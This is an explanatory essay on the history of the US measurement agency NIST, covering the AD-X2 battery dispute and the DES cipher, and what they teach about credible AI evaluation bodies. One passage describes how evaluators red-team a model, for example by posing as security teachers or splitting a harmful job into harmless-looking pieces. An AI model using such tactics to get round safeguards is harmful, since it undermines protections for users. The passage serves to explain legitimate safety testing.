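# What the history of the US standards agency teaches about trustworthy AI evaluation institutions

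## What a national measurement body does, and how AI testing came to be part of one

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the national measurement agency of the United States, a government laboratory within the Department of Commerce. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards (NBS) and renamed it in 1988. Its staff maintain the country's reference units, develop test methods and help to write technical standards, most of them voluntary. Since 2023 NIST has also housed the federal centre that tests advanced AI models. The centre opened as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and had taken a third name by October 2026.

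A public body's test of an AI model is of little use unless the model's maker, the maker's critics and the government of the day all have some reason to accept the result. NBS and NIST faced this problem long before AI, with products as different as battery additives and encryption. Politicians, vendors, budget-cutters and an intelligence agency have pressured them. The outcomes are evidence of which arrangements keep a testing body believable.

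### From the Bureau of Standards to NIST

At the end of the nineteenth century the United States had few authoritative standards. NIST's *The Founding*, a short official history, records one man's complaint that he had to contend with eight different "authoritative" values for the gallon. Electrical firms often ended up in court because there were no agreed measures, and American companies had to send instruments abroad for calibration (comparison with a more accurate instrument). The existing office of weights and measures had a tiny staff, and there was some hostility to Washington telling industry what standards to use. Leading scientists and industrialists campaigned for a proper laboratory, mainly to serve electrical manufacturers, so the Bureau's earliest supporters included some of the businesses whose equipment it would measure.

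Congress set out the Bureau's work on 3 March 1901 in *An Act To establish the National Bureau of Standards* (1901). The Bureau was to keep the national standards, compare other people's standards with them, test and calibrate measuring apparatus, and determine physical constants and the properties of materials where nobody else could supply accurate enough data. It could do this for any level of government and for any school, scientific society, firm or individual that needed it. It charged private customers a fee but served the federal and state governments for free. Congress gave it no power to order a company to do anything. The President appointed the director with the Senate's consent. A visiting committee of five people from outside the government had to inspect the Bureau at least once a year and report on its scientific work and equipment, but had no power beyond that.

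A fire in Baltimore in 1904 burned down more than 1,500 buildings. Fire crews came from Washington and from as far away as New York, but few of their hoses fitted the local hydrants. According to NIST, the Bureau had collected more than 600 sizes and variations of hose coupling in an earlier investigation, and after the fire it helped choose a national standard. Cities still had to decide for themselves whether to change their hydrants.

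The Bureau began in the Treasury. It moved to the new Department of Commerce and Labor in February 1903, according to the notes to the federal code that CustomsMobile reproduces, and that department became the Department of Commerce in March 1913, when Congress split off Labor. The Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988 changed the agency more, renaming it NIST and widening its mission. The act's purpose, in the wording that NIST quotes, was to "enhance the competitiveness of American industry" while keeping the agency's traditional role in measurement.

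The law still contains that mixture. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* lists helping industry develop technology first and keeping the national standards of measurement second. The order may not be a ranking, but Congress has told one laboratory both to help American companies succeed and to produce measurements that those companies may not like.

### Reference units, test methods and voluntary standards

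Maintaining units of measurement is the oldest part of NIST's work and the easiest to check. NIST alone is responsible in the United States for "realizing" the base units of the International System of Units, which means turning the written definition of a unit such as the kilogram into a physical value that others can compare against. A manufacturer sends its best instrument to NIST, where staff measure it against their own, and then uses the returned instrument to check the ones on the factory floor. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* reports more than 575 such calibration services, with uses from aircraft altimeters to X-ray imaging.

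NIST also sells more than 1,000 reference materials, which are samples whose composition or properties its chemists and physicists have carefully measured. A food laboratory can buy one, measure it with its own equipment and compare the result with NIST's certified value. This is a good model of how a measurement body earns trust. Many laboratories have the same material, including some abroad that are free to criticize NIST, so someone would probably notice if the certified value were wrong.

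A test method extends the same idea from quantities to products. It is a procedure precise enough that two laboratories following it on the same article should get the same result. Congress has charged NIST with developing such methods for materials, structures, equipment and systems, including those the government uses, and other agencies pay NIST for research and tests. For fiscal year 2026, NIST expected to provide about $110 million of research and supporting services to federal sponsors, with more than a third of the money coming from the Department of Defense. This work is useful and mostly routine, but it makes some of NIST's income depend on agencies with their own interests.

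Standards, in the everyday sense, are also written documents that set out agreed rules for how to make, describe or test something. Private organisations write most of them by consensus, and NIST takes part as one expert among many. More than 400 of its technical staff sit on over 1,600 committees. A regulator can later turn a voluntary standard into a legal requirement, and a large buyer can write it into contracts, but the compulsion then comes from the regulator or the buyer.

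Congress has spelled out the limits in one area. When NIST develops guidance on cyber risks to critical infrastructure, such as power grids, the U.S. Code forbids its director to require specific solutions or products. It also forbids any federal, state, tribal or local agency to regulate a company using information the company shared with NIST for this work. The evident reason is that companies will talk more freely to a laboratory that cannot punish them. The protection does not cover information that a company shares with NIST for other purposes.

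### FIPS, the standards that bind

Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) are the main exception to the voluntary pattern. NIST develops these computing standards for federal agencies when it finds no acceptable industry standard for a government need. NIST's *Compliance FAQs* explain that not every FIPS is mandatory, but that agencies cannot waive one that is. The duty also applies to companies with government contracts. Many other companies use FIPS voluntarily, so NIST's choices for federal agencies can end up in commercial products. FIPS do not apply to national security systems, which include military and intelligence networks.

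NIST's *Procedures for Developing FIPS (Federal Information Processing Standards) Publications* describes how the agency develops a standard. NIST first announces publicly that it intends to write one and takes comments, typically for 30 to 90 days. It may then invite outsiders to submit designs, such as encryption algorithms, and to help test them. Next, it publishes a draft or its chosen design, takes comments again, and revises. Once NIST's management has approved the text, it goes to the Secretary of Commerce, a member of the President's cabinet, whose approval makes it an official standard. NIST commits to following "many or all" of these steps and may change their order.

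### Size and money

More than a third of NIST's appropriation goes to outside recipients. NIST reports an appropriation of $1.847 billion for fiscal year 2026 and a planned workforce equivalent to 3,127 full-time staff, excluding a separate semiconductor subsidy programme. According to *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT or Committee) Minutes* (2026), $663 million of the appropriation is money that Congress has earmarked for others and that NIST only passes on. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put the budget without earmarks at $1.184 billion. Of that, the laboratory programmes receive $844 million and the AI testing centre has $11 million, or about 1%. NIST also lost 17% of its staff in 2025, as Zhang reported in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (2026).

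### Why such a body has to be believed

Unlike a regulator, NIST mostly cannot fine a company that rejects its findings, so its published values, test results and standards take effect only when engineers, purchasers, judges and foreign laboratories choose to rely on them. It therefore depends on technical credibility, which is the readiness of informed outsiders, including opponents, to accept a body's findings because they can see how the body reached them. This is narrower than a good reputation, since a company that dislikes both the result and the agency may still accept the result if its own engineers can repeat the measurement.

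A laboratory can lose technical credibility without anyone acting in bad faith. It may get something wrong, or it may be right but unable to show it because the data are secret or the method is too vague for anyone else to repeat. Better science corrects errors, but overcoming secrecy requires disclosure, which a sponsor or a company under test sometimes will not permit.

A measurement body can also be captured, meaning that a party with a stake in the outcome, such as a company, a ministry or another agency, steers its findings or rules. This can happen without bribery. A sponsor can fund some questions and not others, a company can decide what testers get to see, and a better-staffed agency can supply expertise that the laboratory lacks. Capture is worthwhile because people may go on trusting the body for years, and during that time its reputation protects a choice someone else made.

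Political changes or budget cuts can disrupt a laboratory even when its work is sound and honest. A new administration may remove the director or rewrite the mission, and Congress may cut the funding. Findings already published remain as sound as they were, but the people who could defend or repeat them may be gone. NIST's structure exposes it to these risks because the President picks its director, it reports to a cabinet secretary, and Congress approves most of its funding each year.

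These dangers make one another worse. A laboratory short of public money will rely more on paying sponsors, and once outsiders discover capture, they start to doubt the honest results too. A remedy for one danger can also worsen another. Industry fees would partly offset a budget cut but give industry influence over the agency. Serving the current administration closely may protect the agency until the next election but hurt its standing with the other party. A single safeguard seems unlikely to cover all these dangers, so it helps to ask which one was actually present in each episode.

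### What an AI evaluation is

An AI evaluation is a structured test of how a model behaves on chosen tasks. Suppose a company is about to release a model that is very good at writing software. To measure what the model can do, testers run a capability test. They build a simulated office network, turn off the model's built-in refusals, tell it to break in, and count how many of fifty attempts succeed. They then run a safeguard test, which measures how hard it is for a user to get the model to use that dangerous ability. For this they take the version that customers will get, which should refuse such requests, and try to persuade it to comply. They might pose as security teachers or split the job into harmless-looking pieces. Either test, or both, can be part of a pre-deployment evaluation, in which the company gives testers access to the model before it goes on sale.

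The federal centre does a good deal of this by agreement. On the page for NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, as the centre is now called, its tasks include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of abilities that might threaten national security, above all in cyberattack, biology and chemical weapons. It had agreements with leading developers to test models before release by March 2026, according to the visiting committee's minutes. (The odd name follows an executive order of September 2026 in which President Trump told agencies to replace "AI" with "superintelligence" or "SI", as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). At NIST, "SI" already stood for the International System of Units.)

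Measuring an AI model is harder than measuring a gallon, and the difficulties make the results harder to trust. There is no reference unit for the ability to help with a cyberattack, so the result depends on which tasks the testers choose. When a model fails a task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to draw it out. The developer also decides which version of the model the testers see and for how long. Publishing everything is the usual way to earn trust, but it partly spoils the test, because a developer who has seen the questions can train the next model on them.

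### Why the centre went to NIST

NIST had been evaluating what it now calls SI since the late 1960s, starting with systems for matching fingerprints. It has since run hundreds of evaluations covering thousands of systems, by the count in its *SI measurement and evaluation*. These have typically measured accuracy and robustness. Experience with fingerprint tests carries over only partly to testing whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Examiners know which fingerprints match, but they have no equally clear answer key for the weapons test.

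The case for putting the centre inside NIST in 2023 rested at least as much on the agency's standing as on this experience. President Biden had asked NIST to test the safety of AI after the release of ChatGPT made it a national priority. The clearest explanations of the choice come from a year later, in Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024). NIST was not a regulator, so companies had less to fear from letting it in. Its departing director, Laurie Locascio, described decades of work with companies and a "pretty seamless relationship" with them. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, liked that it served every part of the government, and the policy researcher Dean Ball said it had supporters in both parties. Industry groups whose members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta were asking Congress to fund the centre and make it permanent.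 Supporters hoped that NIST's reputation would secure developers' cooperation and give the centre some protection from party politics. These were partly the arguments of people defending the centre before a change of government, and a critic worried about capture would point to the same easy relationship with companies that Locascio described. The goodwill was also mainly towards NIST itself, while much of its new AI work stemmed from a presidential order that the incoming President had promised to repeal.

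## The battery additive dispute of 1953

The agency had faced a hostile new administration before. In the spring of 1953 Sinclair Weeks, the new Secretary of Commerce, forced out Allen Astin, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, after the Bureau reported that a battery additive called AD-X2 did not work. Astin had his job back by the end of August. The Bureau's measurements were sound but did not settle the dispute on their own, and the additive's seller kept his business.

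### An additive with satisfied customers

Product testing was a very small part of the Bureau's work. According to NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of the agency's official history, tests for regulators cost about $25,000 in 1952, or 0.05% of the Bureau's spending. The main customers were the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, and the Post Office Department, which pursued mail fraud. As a rule, the Bureau tested branded goods only when another government agency asked, gave the results to that agency alone, and left brand names out of its own publications. It could publish general findings about a class of products.

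Battery additives were one such class. A lead-acid car battery produces current as the lead and lead dioxide on its plates turn into lead sulfate, and charging reverses the reaction. If a battery stands discharged for a long time, the fine sulfate crystals grow into a hard mass that resists charging. From about 1915, companies sold powders and liquids that they said would cure this problem, called sulfation. The Bureau began testing these products in 1919 and never found one that helped. It published that conclusion in a 1931 circular that named no brands.

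Jess Ritchie, a self-taught engineer and former bulldozer operator in Oakland, California, was selling AD-X2 by 1948. That April his consultant Merle Randall, a respected retired chemistry professor, wrote to the Bureau to argue that the powder was different from other battery additives. Randall described it as a mixture of sodium sulfate and magnesium sulfate (dried Glauber's salt and Epsom salt), and the Bureau had tested such mixtures many times. Ritchie wanted AD-X2 exempted from the Bureau's general verdict on additives, arguing that the Bureau had not tested his product. The Better Business Bureau in Oakland and Senator William Knowland also asked for a test, but the Bureau declined.

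The Bureau then made some mistakes that later helped Ritchie. George Vinal, who ran the battery section, included AD-X2 in some tests in January 1949 but told no one outside the Bureau. In June he answered another request by saying that the Bureau tested commercial products only for government agencies. He had also asked the National Better Business Bureau, a private group that campaigned against additives, whether the Bureau should update its circular. The FTC formally requested a test in March 1950, after complaints from that group and from the battery trade, and the Bureau reported in May that it had found no benefit. Ritchie kept claiming that there had been no test, so in July the director, Edward Condon, let the National Better Business Bureau publish a statement that named AD-X2. NIST's history concludes that the Bureau followed its policy throughout the affair, but it also describes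 this permission as a breach of that policy.

Ritchie's sales soared after *Newsweek* took his side, then fell after the Bureau published fuller results in January 1951. He asked his distributors to write to Congress, and 28 senators and one congressman wrote to the Bureau about AD-X2 between July and December. The Post Office requested its own test that September. Both agencies requested more tests in early 1952 because a legal case needed samples that the agency itself had supplied, and the Bureau had used samples from Oakland or had not made clear which samples it had used.

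### The test of 1952

Astin became acting director in the autumn of 1951. He hoped to end the argument by testing AD-X2 with a procedure that Ritchie had written and called the "suicide test". The two men negotiated terms in May 1952, and charging began on 3 June.

The National Bureau of Standards obtained 21 batteries that had become sulfated in storage. Under Astin's terms, which appear in the appendices to the Bureau's *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), each was to be regrouped into two six-volt batteries, for a total of 42. Ritchie could inspect and repair them before the test. Half would get AD-X2, and the other half would be charged the same way as controls. Statisticians devised a random procedure for choosing which to treat. Only Astin held the key, so the staff who took the readings did not know which batteries contained the powder. In his reply to the Bureau, Ritchie asked for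 some treated and untreated batteries to sit in separate cases so that heat could not pass between them.

Staff recorded voltage, temperature and the density of the acid during charging, then measured how much energy each battery delivered. According to Ritchie's procedure, plates from treated batteries would also be visibly sound, while those from untreated batteries would fall apart under pressure. A panel that included Ritchie examined plates from five treated and five untreated batteries without knowing which were which.

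The panel could not tell them apart, and the Bureau reported in July that the additive had no beneficial effect. Its 1953 report on this test and later ones gives figures for 22 batteries sulfated in storage. After a full charge, the 11 treated batteries delivered an average of 208.3 watt-hours and the 11 untreated ones 205.9. The difference was not statistically significant, so ordinary variation between batteries could easily explain it.

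The test's weak point was a rule in Ritchie's procedure that called for drawing off acid and adding water whenever the acid became more than 1.28 times as dense as water. AD-X2 made the acid slightly denser, so this rule could have led staff to dilute the treated batteries more often than the untreated ones. Astin believed that he and Ritchie had agreed on a higher limit, with any dilution applied to treated and untreated batteries alike, but nobody put it in writing. After the results came out, Ritchie denied agreeing, called the change "ruinous" and listed nine others. According to the Bureau, his representative had watched throughout and Ritchie had never asked to stop the test. He might well have found some other objection, but a signed protocol would have taken the Bureau very little effort.

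No test could have shown that AD-X2 never helps any battery under any conditions. AI testers face the same difficulty when a model fails a task.

### How the MIT results became an endorsement

Ritchie's ally Blake O'Connor, a staff member of the Senate's small business committee, asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for an independent test. Harold Weber, an MIT professor who had already tried AD-X2 on his own initiative, led the work. The Bureau turned down an invitation to take part because it thought Ritchie's side would more readily accept bad news from MIT alone.

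In December 1952, Weber's team reported several differences between treated and untreated cells, which it had tested in very dilute acid like that in a nearly flat battery. Treated cells formed much smaller bubbles while charging, for example, and seemed to run cooler. The team did not report whether any of these differences was useful. James Beattie, one of its members, wrote that AD-X2 certainly had an effect but that he could not connect it with any benefit in normal use.

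The committee's press release left out Beattie's comment but included a commentary by the chemist Keith Laidler. Ritchie had hired Laidler as a consultant, but the release presented him as a consultant to the committee. Laidler wrote that the tests gave "complete support to the claims of the manufacturer". The tests had found only that the powder did something, not that it worked, but most readers had no way of knowing this, so it appeared to the public that two eminent laboratories had contradicted each other.

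The National Bureau of Standards repeated the experiments and could confirm only one of MIT's eight findings, the smaller bubbles, which an ordinary mixture of the two salts also produced. The Bureau also found a slight gain in output when the acid was very dilute and the battery discharged slowly. The gain disappeared with acid of normal strength or at high currents, such as the 300 amperes or more needed to start a car.

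The Bureau did go too far in one respect, by concluding that AD-X2 was slightly harmful in heavy use. By its own account, it had made statistical checks only where a difference favoured the additive. That is a reasonable way to test a claim of benefit, but it leaves the claim of harm less well supported.

### Weeks and the verdict of the market

The Post Office held its fraud hearing in October 1952. Ritchie chose not to attend, and on 24 February 1953 the Post Office stopped his mail. By then President Eisenhower had taken office promising to help business. Weeks, a former president of the National Association of Manufacturers, was getting letters from Ritchie's supporters, and a company where he had been a director believed that AD-X2 had revived an expensive battery. Weeks and the chairman of the Senate committee appealed to the Postmaster General, who suspended the fraud order after three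 days. Weeks's assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, then stopped the Bureau from giving the public any information about additives. On 24 March Sheaffer told Astin that Weeks wanted his resignation, which no Secretary had ever asked of a Bureau director before.

A week later Weeks told the Senate committee that the Bureau was not objective enough because it ignored "the play of the market place". Scientists ridiculed the remark, but there was a serious argument behind it. Ritchie's customers included experienced battery technicians and fleet managers, who kept reordering with their own money. If so many practical buyers disagreed with one laboratory, the laboratory may have been measuring the wrong thing. The Bureau's tests were much shorter than the life of a battery, and it had condemned this whole type of product before testing AD-X2. The Bureau could not regulate, but its reports could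 lead to an FTC complaint or a fraud order that a small company could not afford to fight.

The evidence does not support most of this argument. A fleet manager who treats every weak battery can see how many recover, but not how many would have recovered without treatment. Ritchie told customers to clean the terminals and charge the battery slowly, which helps a neglected battery with or without the powder. Astin told the senators that a fleet owner's experience would mean something if he had treated half his batteries and left the rest alone. The Army had done much the same with 200 batteries and found no benefit. Sales were also poor evidence, because they had risen and fallen with Ritchie's publicity.

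Weeks was right about the Bureau's indirect power, though. When Senator Homer Ferguson raised it at the later hearings, Astin replied that the Bureau only found facts and left regulation to others. NIST's *Standing Up for Scientific Integrity* makes a similar defense, correctly noting that the Bureau never took a position on whether AD-X2 should stay on the market. But a wrong result could still have destroyed Ritchie's company. He was entitled to see the evidence against him and have someone independent check it, and counting satisfied customers was not an adequate substitute for that.

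### How Astin got his job back

Newspapers reported the dismissal on 31 March. History Today's *AD-X2* reports that on 3 April employees found two dozen carnations at the Bureau's gates, with a card in memory of Astin and the Bureau's traditions. Scientific societies protested, including the American Physical Society, whose president was Enrico Fermi. Its council declared that scientists must not shade their conclusions under political pressure, according to APS News' *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (2024). As many as 400 Bureau employees threatened to leave.

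Weeks could not easily ignore that threat. Defence research made up 85% of the Bureau's programme, and the head of its weapons work warned that losing staff would set back the country's development of guided missiles.

Weeks also needed the scientists' cooperation, because he had promised the Senate an outside inquiry and wanted the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, to review the battery work. The Academy's president, Detlev Bronk, also sat on the Bureau's visiting committee. Bronk refused to take on the review unless Astin stayed at least temporarily. Weeks agreed on 17 April, the day before Astin's resignation was due to take effect.

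The Senate committee held five days of hearings in June. Astin testified for about eight hours, and the chairman, Edward Thye, kept asking how so many hard-headed businessmen could be wrong. Of the twelve witnesses other than Ritchie, Astin and Weber, eleven spoke in favour of AD-X2. Weber helped the Bureau more, testifying that MIT's experiments supported no definite conclusion about the product's commercial value and that Laidler's interpretation was his own. The historian of science Martin (2025) argues that the Bureau's statistical reasoning convinced scientists but was too opaque to persuade politicians. Thye told Astin that he would like to have him as a friend, but he still doubted the Bureau's conclusions at the end.

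In late August Weeks announced that Astin would stay. He had asked the visiting committee for a list of candidates for the job, and its members had unanimously urged him to keep Astin. The Academy's committee, which included two professors of statistics, did not report until 30 October. It called the Bureau's battery testing "excellent" and found the evidence adequate to support the Bureau's view that AD-X2 had no merit. NIST's dates put Weeks's decision before this report, although some accounts reverse the order.

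### What protected the Bureau, and how much was luck

The promise of a review therefore helped Astin more than its findings did. It gave Bronk leverage, because he could withhold the review, and it let Weeks back down without admitting he had been wrong about AD-X2. It also moved the technical question to people who understood the statistics and did not answer to Weeks. Astin had proposed an Academy review before his dismissal, which he probably would not have done if he had doubted his staff's data.

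Those data were orderly enough for outsiders to check. The Bureau had published its results in 1951 and negotiated the 1952 test with its main opponent. In March 1953 a Commerce official told the Bureau's publications chief to burn every copy of the 1951 circular. The two settled for locking the copies away, and the head of the photographic laboratory photographed the underlying data so that they would survive. The public saw less than the Academy did. The Bureau's full report of April 1953 was marked restricted, and according to a note on it, NIST's director approved its public release in October 2015.

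Astin's conduct also helped. At the hearings he spoke only about what he knew for certain, even though his staff had plausible explanations for why customers were satisfied. He also did not attack Weeks in public. He had not always been so restrained. Laidler claimed that Astin berated him at a meeting in July 1952 and threatened to speak to the head of his university department. Astin's deputy for chemistry did write to the department head two days later.

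The House Un-American Activities Committee, which investigated people it suspected of communist sympathies, had pursued Astin's predecessor, Condon, while he was director. Condon resigned in August 1951, under attack from the committee and distressed by the rise of McCarthyism, according to NIST's *Divestiture and Reaffirmation, 1950-1957*. Martin traces the hostility to Condon's outspoken liberalism. The Bureau could answer a complaint about batteries with a blind test, but it had no comparable way to defend its director against accusations of disloyalty.

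Luck played a large part in Astin's return. Martin reports that the visiting committee had doubts about him and at first considered using the dispute to bring in someone its members liked better. Condon would have been a much easier target for the same senators. Weber could have kept quiet about Laidler's use of his results. The timing was also lucky, because the staff's threat to resign would have carried much less weight after the Bureau lost its weapons divisions that September.

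### What the affair left unsettled

Ritchie did better with the regulators than the Bureau did. The Postmaster General cancelled the fraud order on 20 August 1953, two months before the Academy's committee reported. He cited the disagreement over AD-X2's merits and insufficient proof that Ritchie had intended to deceive. A fraud order required proof of intent, which battery tests could not provide.

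The FTC's case was about false advertising, so the science should have counted for more. The commission filed its complaint in March 1954 and held 103 sessions, some of them around the country to hear from users. In November 1955 its examiner ruled for Ritchie, finding that the users' testimony offset the scientific evidence, and the full commission dismissed the complaint in May 1956. Ritchie then began advertising AD-X2 as tested and approved by the government, and the FTC ordered him to stop in 1960. He also sued the government for $2.4 million but asked for a dismissal after seeing its defence, and the case ended in December 1961.

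A second review committee, under Mervin Kelly of Bell Telephone Laboratories, recommended that the Secretary and the director divide responsibility for policy on testing commercial products, to keep the Bureau out of politics. The Bureau eventually gave up such tests. As far as NIST's historian could determine, nobody ever lifted Weeks's ban on distributing the 1951 circular.

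## The Data Encryption Standard and the NSA's first involvement

The Bureau entered the battery dispute with its own chemists and more than thirty years of its own test results. But when it set out in the early 1970s to choose a cipher for government computers, it had nobody who could judge one. It turned to the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications and also breaks foreign codes. The resulting cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), became the most widely used in the world. For about fifteen years, outsiders could not tell whether the NSA had made it stronger or weaker. The agency had pushed for a shorter key, but had also helped protect the cipher against attacks more sophisticated than trying every key.

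### A public cipher and nobody to judge it

The Brooks Act of 1965 made the Bureau responsible for federal computer standards, and in 1972 it began a programme to protect the data in government computers. Encryption uses a secret key to scramble a message so that only someone with the key can easily read it. *The Data Encryption Standard* (Smid and Branstad, 1988) explains that the Bureau wanted one published method for everybody because two computers can exchange encrypted data only if both use the same method. Since opponents would know the method too, its security had to depend entirely on the key.

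Hardly anyone outside the military and the intelligence agencies knew how to design an encryption standard. The Bureau did not have a single cryptographer on its staff in 1973, according to *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022), a study of a later standard in which the NSA planted a backdoor. Ruth Davis, who ran the Bureau's computer institute, asked the NSA to evaluate any designs that came in, or to supply one if none did. That year the Bureau also hired Dennis Branstad from the NSA to lead the project.

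The Bureau's first public call for designs, in May 1973, drew plenty of interest but no usable designs. IBM answered a second call in August 1974 with a cipher that came out of its work for banks. Lloyds Bank had asked IBM in 1971 how to secure its cash dispensers, and a team under Walter Tuchman had been developing Lucifer, an earlier IBM cipher, for that purpose.

The NSA helped to shape the IBM design that it was officially judging, according to Thomas Johnson's internal history of the agency, which the NSA has partly declassified. After the first call failed, the NSA started work on its own cipher. It then learned of Tuchman's project, gave him a security clearance and brought him in to work on the design jointly. The Bureau had no other expert adviser to evaluate the design.

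The Bureau published the whole algorithm for comment in March 1975 and issued it unchanged as a FIPS in January 1977. DES encrypts 64 bits at a time. It splits them in half and then, in each of sixteen rounds, uses one half and part of the key to alter the other. In every round, eight fixed lookup tables called S-boxes each replace six bits with four. Every other step can be written as linear equations, which a computer could quickly solve for the key, so the cipher's strength depends heavily on the contents of these tables. Critics objected to the tables and to the length of the key.

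### The 56-bit key

IBM had wanted a 64-bit key and the NSA a shorter one, and they settled on 56 bits. The length matters because an attacker who knows no shortcut has to try keys one by one (a brute-force attack), and each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try.

In October 1975 Martin Hellman of Stanford University wrote to the Bureau on behalf of himself and Whitfield Diffie. They thought DES was probably safe from commercial rivals but perhaps extremely vulnerable to an intelligence agency. Hellman described a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second. It could try all 2^56 possible keys, about 7.2 × 10^16, in about 20 hours, and would find the right one in half that time on average. With a 64-bit key the same search would take 256 times as long, or about seven months.

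The two men put the machine's cost at $20 million. According to Clayton, a Cambridge computer scientist, the design in their 1977 paper would recover one key a day. Over five years, each key would cost about $11,000, excluding running costs, which is a small sum for a government that wants to read another country's bank transfers.

The Bureau held two workshops on the objections in 1976. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records that participants in the first, on hardware, estimated that such a machine would cost at least $72 million and did not expect one before 1990. Tuchman personally guessed about $200 million and did not believe anyone would build it. Hellman replied that the time needed for a calculation was falling tenfold every five years.

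A longer key might not have been hard to provide. Smid and Branstad later wrote that vendors and users agreed the key could have been longer at little extra cost, but they also mention a fear that any change in the key's length would make DES equipment impossible to export. A Bureau official told the second workshop that, according to Motorola, making its chip 10% more complex would probably delay production by about two years. The workshop concluded that 56 bits were adequate for business at the time and that 48 would be too few for most uses.

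In July 1998 a machine built by two companies and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours. Cryptography Research's *DES Key Search Project* gives the machine's speed as more than 92 billion keys a second and its budget as under $250,000. At that speed a full search takes about nine days, so the team was fairly lucky to find the key after trying roughly a quarter of the possible keys.

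The 1998 machine was about eleven times slower than the one Diffie and Hellman had imagined, at about an eightieth of the price. Before inflation, a given search speed therefore cost about a seventh of what they had estimated, whereas Hellman's rule implied that the cost would fall more than ten-thousandfold over two decades. The comparison is rough because most of the 1998 budget went on one-time design work, but the original $20 million estimate was probably much too low. Diffie and Hellman were still right that the key would become too short while banks were relying on it.

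### The secret tables

Nobody could do a similar calculation for the S-boxes. At the second workshop, in September 1976, a participant from Bell Labs remarked that the tables looked constructed rather than random. Tuchman agreed. He said IBM had chosen them to make the cipher stronger, but had learned when it sought permission to export the cipher that some of the design principles were classified. The NSA had asked IBM not to reveal those principles or the attacks it had tried on its own cipher. NIST's short history, *Data Encryption Standard*, adds that Tuchman told one of the workshops he had changed the S-boxes to meet a security requirement he had not previously known about.

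Critics feared a backdoor, which they called a "trap door". Whoever chose the tables might have hidden a pattern in them that would let the designer read messages nobody else could. John Scantlin's company, Lexar, was considering DES for large money transfers. He said they understood how the algorithm worked but not why, and grew more uneasy the more they analysed the tables. Diffie asked how a federal standard could rest on classified principles.

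The chairman, Julian Bigelow, thought the idea of a trap door was foolish, and a Bureau official invited the critics to show what was wrong with the S-boxes. This was a hard request to meet, because outsiders cannot find a good trap door. Still, the critics had found nothing serious, and Tuchman said that 17 person-years of analysis had turned up no shortcut. Robert Morris of Bell Labs took a middle position. He expected well-designed S-boxes to be better than random ones, but he was shocked that IBM would not discuss the design.

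Some participants wanted a procedure that would make trust unnecessary. David Kahn, a historian of codes, asked why the designers did not pick the tables out of a hat. Others suggested combining three sets of tables, chosen separately by IBM, the Bureau and a professional engineering society, so that no single party could control the result. Either method would have made a trap door much harder to plant. But both would probably have weakened DES, and almost nobody in the room was free to explain why.

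The workshop still recommended adopting the standard. Hellman conceded that it was probably the best one available, but insisted that the government declassify the design material.

### Differential cryptanalysis

The explanation emerged around 1990, when two Israeli researchers published a new way to attack ciphers. Their method, differential cryptanalysis, tracks how the difference between two related messages changes as a cipher encrypts them.

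The attacker needs a way to make the target's machine encrypt messages of the attacker's choosing, and picks pairs of messages that differ in a few known bits. In each round, the cipher mixes in the key by flipping some of the bits, but it flips the same ones in both messages, so the unknown key doesn't affect where they differ. The S-boxes then change the difference, and some changes are more likely than others. By linking the most likely changes from round to round, the attacker can predict a difference that should occasionally appear in the encrypted messages. When it does, the attacker can work backwards to some bits of the key.

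Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* described an attack that could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, and versions with up to fifteen rounds faster than trying every key. The full sixteen-round cipher was much harder to break. A later version of the attack needed about 1.6 × 10^14 chosen messages encrypted on the target's own machine, which was impractical.

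This was deliberate, according to Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. Don Coppersmith, who had helped design the S-boxes at IBM, wrote that the team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had built the tables to resist it. One of its rules was that, for any difference between two inputs to a table, no more than 8 of the 32 possible pairs could give the same difference between the outputs. An attacker's prediction for one table would therefore be right at most a quarter of the time. Other rules forced differences to spread across many tables. If the attacker's pattern has to pass through ten tables, and each acts independently, it has at most about one chance in a million of surviving. Tables chosen at random would probably have broken some of these rules.

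IBM kept the rules secret after discussions with the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed an attack that worked against many other ciphers. Coppersmith was defending his own work, and readers have to rely partly on his word for what IBM knew in 1974. But anyone can check whether the published tables obey his rules, and outsiders had already worked out several of the rules from the tables alone.

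The NSA's share of the improvement is less clear. At the workshop, Tuchman said IBM had reached the classified principles independently. Johnson writes in his history that the NSA worked closely with IBM to strengthen the S-boxes. Either way, the NSA wanted the S-boxes to be strong, and nobody has shown that they contain a trap door.

### The Senate inquiry and the declassified history

By late 1977, when the Senate's intelligence committee began investigating, the suspicion had spread beyond DES. That July an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, had written to the same engineering society to warn that papers on cryptography might violate export rules, and the press had interpreted his letter as official pressure. The committee's staff interviewed people from the NSA, the Bureau, IBM and elsewhere and wrote a classified study.

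The public received a four-page version, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), which concluded that the NSA "did not tamper with the design of the algorithm in any way". The agency had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was sufficient and had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes, but IBM had made all the relevant decisions. The committee also found that Meyer had acted on his own. It declined to settle how long a brute-force search would take, but reported that most of the scientists it consulted thought DES would be more than adequate for at least five to ten years.

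That last judgment was reasonable, since twenty years passed before the 1998 machine broke a DES key in public. The finding about tampering also seems to have been right, but the committee based it on documents that critics could not read, and they had objected to the same secrecy in DES. Johnson writes that this "clean bill of health" did little to quiet them.

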